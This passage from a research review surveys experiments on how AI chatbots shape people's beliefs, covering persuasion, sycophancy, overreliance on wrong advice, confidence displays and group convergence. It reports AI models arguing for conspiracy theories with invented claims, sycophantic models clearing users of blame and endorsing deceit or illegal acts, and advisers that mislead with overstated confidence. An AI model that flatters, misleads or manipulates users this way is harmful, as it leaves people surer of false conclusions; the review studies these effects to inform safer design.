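The two models differ in size, style and fluency as well as knowledge, so the 1930 cut-off may not explain the whole effect. People answered the second set of questions right after the game, so the change may not have lasted.

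Participants in Yakura and colleagues' study seem to have moved closer to the truth, but possibly for weak reasons. A conspiracy theorist who gives up a belief after learning a relevant fact has a good reason, but a researcher who measured only the change in belief would count both cases as successes.

### Reasons or things that look like reasons

These experiments may show that people respond to reasons, and that earlier attempts to correct false beliefs failed because their evidence was too thin or too general. *Just the Facts* supports this explanation, as does *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), in which a large amount of accurate, balanced information raised Republicans' confidence in American elections. Earlier studies that offered facts on the subject had not. If beliefs like these depended only on loyalty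 or emotional need, more facts should not have changed them.

The other reading, which the promotion experiments favour, is that people respond to anything that looks like a reason. When Claude argued for conspiracy theories, it used false claims about half as often as Grok and Gemini but raised belief by at least as much. People did not need false claims to be misled, and hearing many of them did not put people off. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and they thought it no more biased. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, people gave better ratings to the AI that argued against theories. Neither result suggests that users reliably notice when an AI is misleading them.

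People's own explanations of why they changed their minds are not conclusive, because they can sincerely credit an argument for a change it did not cause. In *Just the Facts*, participants whose belief had weakened mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. But Krügel and colleagues' participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, even though the argument had no effect on what they decided.

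The two readings can be reconciled. A person who reads that investigators measured a certain temperature in a burning building has been given a reason to change their mind, if the figure is real. They can judge whether the figure would matter, but they can't check it in the middle of a conversation. So they may weigh the evidence sensibly and still reach a false conclusion because the AI invented the figure. That would explain why removing evidence weakens persuasion so much, while replacing true evidence with false evidence hardly weakens it. The moral advice experiment is the exception, because people followed a recommendation that came without evidence.

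If this is right, the accuracy of people's conclusions depends heavily on the AI's honesty. The truth had an advantage when GPT-4o was instructed to use only true claims, but listeners did not favor it without that instruction. Someone choosing a chatbot to correct false beliefs should therefore test how it responds when a user or operator asks it to defend one, and should check whether its arguments leave out context, as well as whether each claim is true.

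A further experiment could test how well people can protect themselves by randomly giving some participants time and a search engine to check the AI's claims before they rate their belief again. If people respond to the quality of evidence once they can see it, promotion should lose much of its effect, while debunking should keep most of it. If both stay as strong as before, people are probably responding mostly to the appearance of evidence. Checking may not help, since Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in an AI's wrong answers.

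## When confidence rises without accuracy

An AI system can make people more confident without making them more accurate in two ways. The first is entrenchment, where they keep a conclusion and become surer of it. For example, the manager might tell a chatbot that her software project will pay off, and the chatbot might agree and list reasons. The second is forming a false belief they didn't have before. The manager might have no idea how much the finished system would save, ask the chatbot, and accept a wrong figure that it states confidently.

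A before-and-after test can distinguish these cases, because her answer changes only in the second. They also need different remedies, since preventing flattery doesn't prevent errors about the savings, and a chatbot that says only true things can still leave out the facts that don't suit her.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

Sycophancy might seem to harm only people who enjoy hearing that they are right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that it can also mislead someone who weighs evidence perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. Their argument runs as follows:

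1. A person has seen a little evidence and gives each of several hypotheses some probability.
2. They mention one hypothesis to a chatbot. The more probable they think a hypothesis is, the more likely they are to mention it.
3. The chatbot replies with an example that fits this hypothesis, instead of one picked without regard to what the person said.
4. The person assumes that the example is independent evidence, and raises the probability of whichever hypotheses predict it best.
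5. They ask for more and receive further examples of the same kind.

Suppose either 80% or 20% of customers like a new product, and the true figure is 20%. A hundred managers have read a few early reviews, and each thinks there is a 60% chance the higher figure is right. Sixty tell a chatbot that customers like the product, and 40 say customers dislike it. The chatbot then shows each manager a customer's comment. For the 60, it picks comments as if 80% of customers were happy, and for the 40, as if 20% were.

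By the ordinary rules of probability, a manager who reads a happy comment should move from 60% to about 86%:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.857

A manager who reads an unhappy comment should lower their belief to about 27%. Since 56% of the comments are happy, the average belief afterwards is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, the same as before. The average stays at 0.60 however many comments the managers read, because the chatbot gives them happy and unhappy comments in the proportions they expected.

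Individual managers do change, however. After 20 comments, nearly all of the 60 are almost certain that customers like the product, and nearly all of the 40 are almost certain of the opposite. The 60 are wrong, but nearly all 100 managers would have reached the right answer if the chatbot had picked comments at random from real customers.

The argument depends on the fourth step. A manager who knew the chatbot was matching its comments to her opinion would learn nothing from them. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which each agreeable reply also leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, until they are nearly certain of something false. The article calls this spiral guaranteed, however sceptical the user is at first. But the guarantee applies to a model in which the chatbot's replies are little more than biased evidence,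 and real replies often contain facts the user did not have.

### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the true rule, and they answered again. After one more sequence, they gave a final answer and rating.

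The researchers randomly varied how the AI chose its sequences.

| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, free to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had no instructions to agree with users, yet they did about as badly at finding the rule as people who saw only sequences that fit their own guess. Their confidence also rose by a similar amount. A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Praise therefore did no more harm here than the default chatbot's choice of examples.

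Random sequences may have worked better than sequences chosen to break the person's rule because a random sequence can break several patterns at once. A sequence chosen to rule out "goes up by two", such as 2, 8, 14, still fits "goes up in equal steps", so the person can replace one narrow rule with another.

More people left the random group early. In that group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the people whose sequences fit their rule. People who felt stuck may have been more likely to quit, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But even if that 16.1% is also missing from the count of final answers, and none of them would have found the rule, the random group's success rate would still be about 25%, roughly four times the default chatbot's.

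Most people in the random group never found the rule, so they had good reason to lose confidence. But losing confidence is not always an improvement. When the AI broke people's rules on purpose, the whole group lost an average of 20.6 points of confidence, while those who failed to find the true rule lost only 15.8. This implies that the few who succeeded, perhaps 14 people, lost something like 50 points, and so trusted the right answer much less than they had trusted their first answer.

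The puzzle suits the theory unusually well because the AI's sequences were almost the only new information people received. The experiment also does not show what happens to beliefs people care about, since most people have no strong feelings about number sequences.

### Politics and personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. The first was about gun control and had four groups, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). One group talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, another to a version that validated their views, and a third to a version that questioned them. The fourth, a comparison group, talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their opinion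 and their certainty before and after the conversation.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the group that talked about pets. Rathje and colleagues write in their summary that it also lowered certainty, but Iyer reports a fall only in extremity. The summary doesn't include the size of the drop in certainty or specify whether the comparison was with the pet group or with people's own earlier ratings, so the result for extremity is firmer.

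These changes are small, and GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had expected it to. But the conversations were brief, and people may discuss politics with a chatbot many times.

The third experiment separated the effects of flattery and facts. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots offered facts. Flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports Batista and Griffiths's argument that the harm comes from selected evidence, and it fits the earlier finding that conspiracy believers changed their minds much less when an AI used no facts. People also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, and they can't correct for a chatbot selecting facts to suit them if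 they don't notice it.

People also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and relatives, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models also endorsed harmful behaviour, such as deceit or illegal acts, 47% of the time.

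The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI in an eight-round conversation. Half talked to a sycophantic model and half to one that was more willing to criticise. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right by about one point and were less willing to apologise or make amends by about half a point. Another 804 people read a single AI reply about an imaginary dispute and answered as if they were the person involved, and the differences were about 2 points and 1.5 points. The 2026 *Science* version covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

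The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report can be used to estimate whether conclusions changed too. In the imaginary disputes, the average rating was about 3.3 after a critical reply and 5.3 after a sycophantic one. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the average reader went from thinking the person was mostly wrong to thinking they were mostly right. For people's own conflicts, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, both above the midpoint. When people judged themselves, flattery may therefore have affected their certainty more than their verdict.

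Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison does not show the effect of using AI versus not using it, because nobody made the judgment without it. The critical model may have caused part of the gap by making people feel more in the wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include such a group, and their ordinary chatbot drew people away from their initial leanings even though most of its arguments supported those leanings. The chatbot was about as sycophantic as 54 other models were on average when the researchers sent them the same opening messages. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did.

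The results most likely differ because the chatbot could add more in one study than in the other. It added only examples in the number puzzle, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, which included investing and forecasting, it could also explain how the decision worked. The manager is therefore most at risk when the chatbot has only her account of the company, because it can then do little more than rearrange her own case. If she also gives it the budget and the complaints from staff, it can use them to challenge her case.

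### People stop saying "I don't know"

Someone with no prior belief to entrench can still adopt a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

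In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

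| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, unpaid | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| Experiment with confidence ratings | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Experiment with payment reminders | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Experiment with automatic advice | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Experiment with confidence ratings | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
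| Experiment with payment reminders | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Experiment with automatic advice | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In one experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and 28% of answers were correct, so confidence nearly matched accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but only 10% of answers were correct.

Payment changed people's conclusions more than their confidence. When money was at stake, people who could choose whether to consult the AI used it less often, and those with access to it gave more correct answers. But in the experiment that measured confidence, payment left the confidence of people with AI almost unchanged, at 73.5. It also restored only a little of their willingness to decline.

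Under this payment rule, people should answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the final experiment, people who saw the AI's advice lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with 0.7 cents for people who didn't. Stakes of ten cents may be too small to make anyone think hard.

These figures do not mean that people were foolish to trust the AI, since they could not have known that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Several leading models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly, so someone who assumed they were using a normal chatbot could reasonably have been fairly confident. Declining less often is also sensible when the advice is good. The experiments did not test whether people decline just as rarely when the AI is usually right, so they show how much damage bad advice can do but not how often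 that damage occurs.

Shaw and Nave call a similar pattern "cognitive surrender". In experiments summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, they secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, even after errors, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. The same results could come from people who think about whom to trust and reasonably expect the AI to know more than they do, rather than from people who give up thinking, as the name suggests. If so, we would expect them to stop trusting an AI that keeps making mistakes.

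### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop trusting an AI adviser that keeps giving wrong answers. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. On the first four, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer.

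Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person felt unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
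| One the person had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser that had been right. Without it, they did not tell the two advisers apart, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Trust started high and fell when feedback exposed errors, but without feedback it showed no sign of changing from one question to the next.

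In the last two rows, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The 67% are therefore people who gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% confident in, because an adviser with a good record told them to. Feedback had correctly taught them that the adviser was usually right, but this made its one mistake more harmful. An organisation whose AI is nearly always right should expect staff to miss many of its rare errors.

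Confidence rose without accuracy most clearly on the questions people felt unsure about. In the experiment with feedback, the advice raised average confidence on the fifth question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The adviser always disagreed with the person and was right half the time, so following it did not improve a person's chance of being right.

People had some ability to judge the arguments. On the first question they discussed, one they had felt very sure about, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People seem better at spotting a false argument when they know something about the subject, but they usually ask for advice about things they don't know.

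The conversation itself was persuasive. On questions people had right and felt sure about, 42% switched after talking to the AI, compared with 17% of those who only saw a message stating its answer. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with changing people's answers. This suggests that a sycophantic tone could lead people to accept a wrong answer as well as harden an old belief, although other features of the conversations may explain the link.

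Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy, as they did on the visual puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues. In a follow-up with 100 people, those who saw an AI's written explanations found the right answer in 16.2% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option instead. The differences between formats could be due to chance, but there was no sign that written explanations helped people catch mistakes.

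### Prompt feedback

Feedback is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 answers from an AI, each with the AI's stated confidence. People judged whether each answer was right and immediately found out if it was. The AI was right half the time, and the researchers randomly varied how it expressed confidence.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
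|---|---|---|
| Well matched to its accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that it was surer when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was always too sure or too cautious. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The researchers explain this with a model in which, after each result, people adjust how much they trust the AI overall and how much attention they pay to changes in its confidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, because people had to give up the assumption that a surer AI is more likely to be right. In that group, 44% had not learned to correct for it by the end.

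The task was much easier than real life. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time. Feedback came within seconds and was never ambiguous. But the manager may wait two years to learn whether her system saved money, and by then a change in prices or staffing may explain the result just as well as the chatbot's advice. An organisation can partly solve this problem by testing staff on old cases with known outcomes. The test should include cases that the AI gets wrong, since people who get feedback only on good advice mainly learn to follow it.

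### Showing the AI's confidence

People can use a confidence display to decide which answers to check without waiting for results. In an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the advice, which was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the accuracy of the advice, and by 2 points when it did not.

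The 20 points are a best case, because Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when it is 90% sure, and marking every mistake would require knowing in advance which answers were wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without a label, so it shows that misleading labels do worse than accurate ones, but not how much a realistic display would add.

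When the AI's confidence labels were inaccurate, people accepted more wrong advice labeled high-confidence and rejected more right advice labeled low-confidence. They also rated the AI as more useful when it expressed high confidence, which gives designers a reason to make it overstate its confidence. In Sun and colleagues' earlier experiment, an overconfident AI's confidence figures made people more overconfident.

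Showing people an AI's actual probabilities does not always make them more accurate. On Cohen and colleagues' law school questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, about as often as people who saw only its answer. An AI can also help people learn to match their confidence to their accuracy, as it did for those judging blood cells, but this is a separate benefit that may need a different display.

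A chatbot's wording also conveys confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. They measured separately how far beliefs moved and how many people switched sides. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides. Making a chatbot sound less certain may therefore make its wrong answers more convincing, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

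### Making chatbots less agreeable

Developers can also instruct a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini such instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, this "objective" version finished with 81.9% correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a highly sycophantic one. All three did equally well on questions where the user didn't push back, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure.

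The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the chatbot.

| Share of discussions | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Highly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Opinion became stronger | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

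The objective version did not make people change their opinions more often. Their confidence fell more often than with the ordinary chatbot, but this result is uncertain. Confidence also fell more often with the highly sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, which is hard to explain if agreement keeps confidence up. The ordinary chatbot's rate of 3.6% may be unusually low by chance. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and average confidence rose by similar amounts with all four versions.

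People rated the objective version lower than the ordinary chatbot, by about 0.8 points for respect and 0.5 points for trust on a five-point scale. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people likewise trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic does not seem to make people like it more. Naveed and Fain found no reliable difference in ratings between the ordinary chatbot and the two sycophantic ones, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies may therefore gain little from making chatbots more sycophantic, but they could lose users by making them less so.

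Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and how often it disagreed. Testing a chatbot that disagreed just as often, but more warmly, would show whether people dislike being contradicted or only disliked this chatbot's tone.

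## Whether people come to think alike

A less agreeable chatbot may protect one person's judgment, but organisations often combine the judgments of several people. A bank may average its analysts' forecasts, and a hospital may have three doctors vote on a scan. Combining judgments helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI system, each person may become more accurate, but their remaining mistakes may become more alike and cancel out less, so the combined judgment can get worse.

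### How better estimates can make a worse average

Suppose five analysts estimate how many customers a company will lose next month, and the true number is 50.

| | Estimates | Average estimate | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30, 40, 55, 65, 70 | 52 | 230 | 226 | 4 |
| With AI | 56, 57, 58, 59, 60 | 58 | 66 | 2 | 64 |

With AI, no analyst is wrong by more than 10, whereas two of them were wrong by 20 without it. But the average of their estimates is now wrong by 8 instead of 2. The last three columns always fit this formula:

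squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

The variance is the average squared difference between each estimate and the group's average, so it measures how much the analysts differ. The formula holds because each analyst's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between their estimate and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring and averaging the errors leaves the variance plus the squared error of the group's average, because differences from an average add up to zero and so the terms that multiply the two parts together cancel.

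The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves similar formulas for other measures of error.

Disagreement isn't valuable in itself under this formula, because an analyst who guesses wildly adds to the average squared error as well as the variance. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes how a group improves only if its average squared error falls by more than its variance. Here the average squared error fell by 164 and the variance by 224, so the group did worse. If the AI had led everyone to exactly 50, the group would have lost nothing, even though the variance would have been zero.

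Shared mistakes also make majority votes less accurate. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one doctor.

### Agreeing on the truth, the AI's view or a compromise

When people's answers move closer together, they may be approaching the truth, the AI's answer, or the middle of their own starting opinions. If the AI had suggested 58 to the analysts, these values would be 50, 58 and 52, respectively. The three are often too close to distinguish on a single question, so researchers need many questions and a study designed so that the three differ clearly.

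| People converge on | What researchers should see | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | People move towards the right answer even when the AI is wrong | Include questions that the AI gets wrong |
| The AI's view | People move towards whatever the AI favours | Randomly vary the AI's answer, or give groups different AI systems |
| A compromise | Each group ends up between its members' starting opinions | Compare groups that started with different opinions |

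The second and third tests don't need a correct answer, so they also work for moral and political questions.

The number of people who come to agree with an AI doesn't alone show whether they were following the evidence or deferring to the AI. In the experiment on chatbot wording, Wu and colleagues found that people switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases, which could reflect either.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to separate movement towards the actual outcome from movement towards the forecasts of three AI models. The study used 179 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Spiro measured how far the website's combined forecast moved on each question, and how much of that movement was in each direction. The combined forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20).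 But once Spiro accounted for movement towards the outcome, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and could have been due to chance.

The study's method is more useful than its result. Spiro took the later forecasts from the start of February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, when few forecasters are likely to have relied on it. The study also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

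Spiro also found that the errors GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. This suggests that a team whose members use different chatbots may gain little diversity, but the figure probably exaggerates the similarity. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no bias about the subject.

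### Medical diagnoses with more varied errors

AI help can also make people's mistakes less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees in China to diagnose lung cancer from scans. They randomly assigned the trainees to have AI help during a 25-minute workshop, while diagnosing 30 new scans, at both stages or at neither. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

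The researchers then took every possible committee of three trainees from the same group and worked out how often a majority vote would have given the right diagnosis. They compared this with how often the vote would have been right if the members' mistakes had been unrelated.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
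| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Trainees who had AI help during diagnosis were more accurate, and voting also helped them more. Their committees came within about 2 points of the accuracy expected if their members' mistakes were unrelated, compared with 5 points for trainees without AI. AI help only in the workshop raised accuracy but widened the gap slightly, to 6 points, perhaps because it taught everyone to look for the same features.

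Trainees who had the AI's help only during diagnosis gave the right answer on 67% of the scans that the AI got wrong, so they were not simply copying it. Without help, many trainees probably got the same difficult scans wrong, and the AI could prevent some of these shared mistakes because it got most scans right. Trainees could also check the AI's prediction against the scan itself. An AI that gives people a summary instead of the original evidence might make their mistakes more alike.

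In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, some had AI help for the first 15 scans but not for the next 15. On the later scans, their individual accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help. Their committees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1%. The benefit of more varied mistakes therefore outlasted the AI help, at least within the session. The committees were only simulated, though, and the AI was wrong on just five scans, so a different set of scans could change the result.

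Other evidence suggests that a loss of diversity is not inevitable. In their forecasting experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that AI assistants harmed the group's combined forecast by making individual forecasts more alike.

An organisation can also keep people's judgments independent by collecting them before anyone sees the AI's answer, then combining the two. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that simulated such groups using more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were the most accurate, because people and models tended to make different errors.

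### Advice from several AI systems

Asking several AI systems might protect people from any one system's mistakes, but people may find it harder to trust their own judgment when all the systems agree. In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Every adviser was right 70% of the time, but the advisers made different mistakes.

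People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% correct versus 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% versus 64%), but not reliably on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task. Confidence rose after the advice in most groups, however many advisers people had.

The table shows what people with three advisers did when most of the advisers disagreed with them.

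| Task | Switched when the advisers were right: unanimous | Switched when right: one dissenter | Kept own answer when the advisers were wrong: unanimous | Kept own answer when wrong: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more willing to keep a correct answer, but also more willing to keep a wrong one. Across all cases where people disagreed with the advisers, their final accuracy was no better with a dissenter than without one, and average accuracy was slightly lower with a dissenter on every task. The researchers did not assign dissent at random, so the cases with a dissenter may have been harder.

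Following a unanimous panel can be sensible if its members make different mistakes, as these advisers did. Agreement among three chatbots trained on similar text is weaker evidence. Designers could tell users how often the systems are right when they all agree, instead of adding a dissenter to every panel.

### Conformity in moral choices

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room has given it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In Russia, 165 participants each judged 18 dilemmas. On 12 of these, some participants heard answers that went against what people there usually say. The answers came from six actors on a video call, from an AI voice that gave only its choice, or from an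 AI voice that added a sentence or two of reasons. A comparison group answered without hearing any other answers. The AI's answers were recordings that a researcher played.

Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and more than the AI that gave none. But their description of how they measured influence is confusing. They describe each score as the distance from answers based on the comparison group, so a low score should indicate independence, yet they treat low scores as conformity. They also found no reliable difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons, but with about 40 people in each group, this doesn't establish that the two had equal influence.

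People's spoken answers differed from their private written answers 56% of the time among those who heard the actors, but only 2.6% of the time among those who heard the AI give reasons. Many people seem to have gone along with the actors in public while privately disagreeing. A secret ballot would reveal that disagreement, but it wouldn't bring back the earlier variety of answers if an AI had changed people's private answers too.

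The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons really changed people's moral judgments. That is possible, but people wrote their private answers during the same session, so the change may not have lasted. The actors also gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether an AI's reasons work differently from a person's. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, moral advice was just as influential without an argument, so the importance of reasons may depend on the dilemma or on how the AI presents itself.

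### How opinions spread between people

People also pass on to others what they learn from AI systems, and AI systems now take part in public discussions. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, using networks of 25 positions arranged in a square. Each position began with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it.

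The researchers scored each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against) and used the variance of these scores to measure how divided the network was. The variance began near 1 and fell to 0.45 in a network of people, to 0.36 on average in networks of only xAI's Grok, and to 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok. In the mixed network, statements against the claim disappeared.

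These differences may mean very little. The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Judging from the published interval, single runs of the Grok networks typically differed from their average by about 0.3, more than the human and mixed networks differed from each other. The instructions also asked people to predict the group's view rather than give their own. When the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion instead, its networks ended at 0.57. These instructions may therefore have produced much of the convergence.

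The effect of an AI may also depend on how varied a group is. In the computer simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral AI moved group opinion less than one personalised to each user's profile. But the neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people, perhaps because it brought in a view the group lacked. The simulations had no human participants, so this idea still needs to be tested on real groups.

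#### Mixing without agreeing

A society can lose diversity because people adopt the same opinion, or because people with different opinions stop talking to each other. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) measured the second in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. Their 711 American participants discussed a political topic in small online chat rooms for four three-minute rounds, and could change rooms after each round. GPT-4o suggested messages for some participants, who could send, edit or ignore them.

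One version suggested messages that firmly defended the person's view. The other also considered the views of others in the room, and suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground. The researchers measured segregation on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean people mostly share rooms with those who agree with them. Segregation fell by 0.135 with the conciliatory suggestions, a significantly steeper trend than without AI. The firm suggestions did not reliably change segregation, although the average opinions in different rooms moved further apart.

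Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position at any point. The conciliatory AI therefore seems to have helped people stay in a room with those who disagreed with them, without making their opinions more alike. A written instruction to be conciliatory had no detectable effect, but the researchers tested it a year later, outside the original random assignment.

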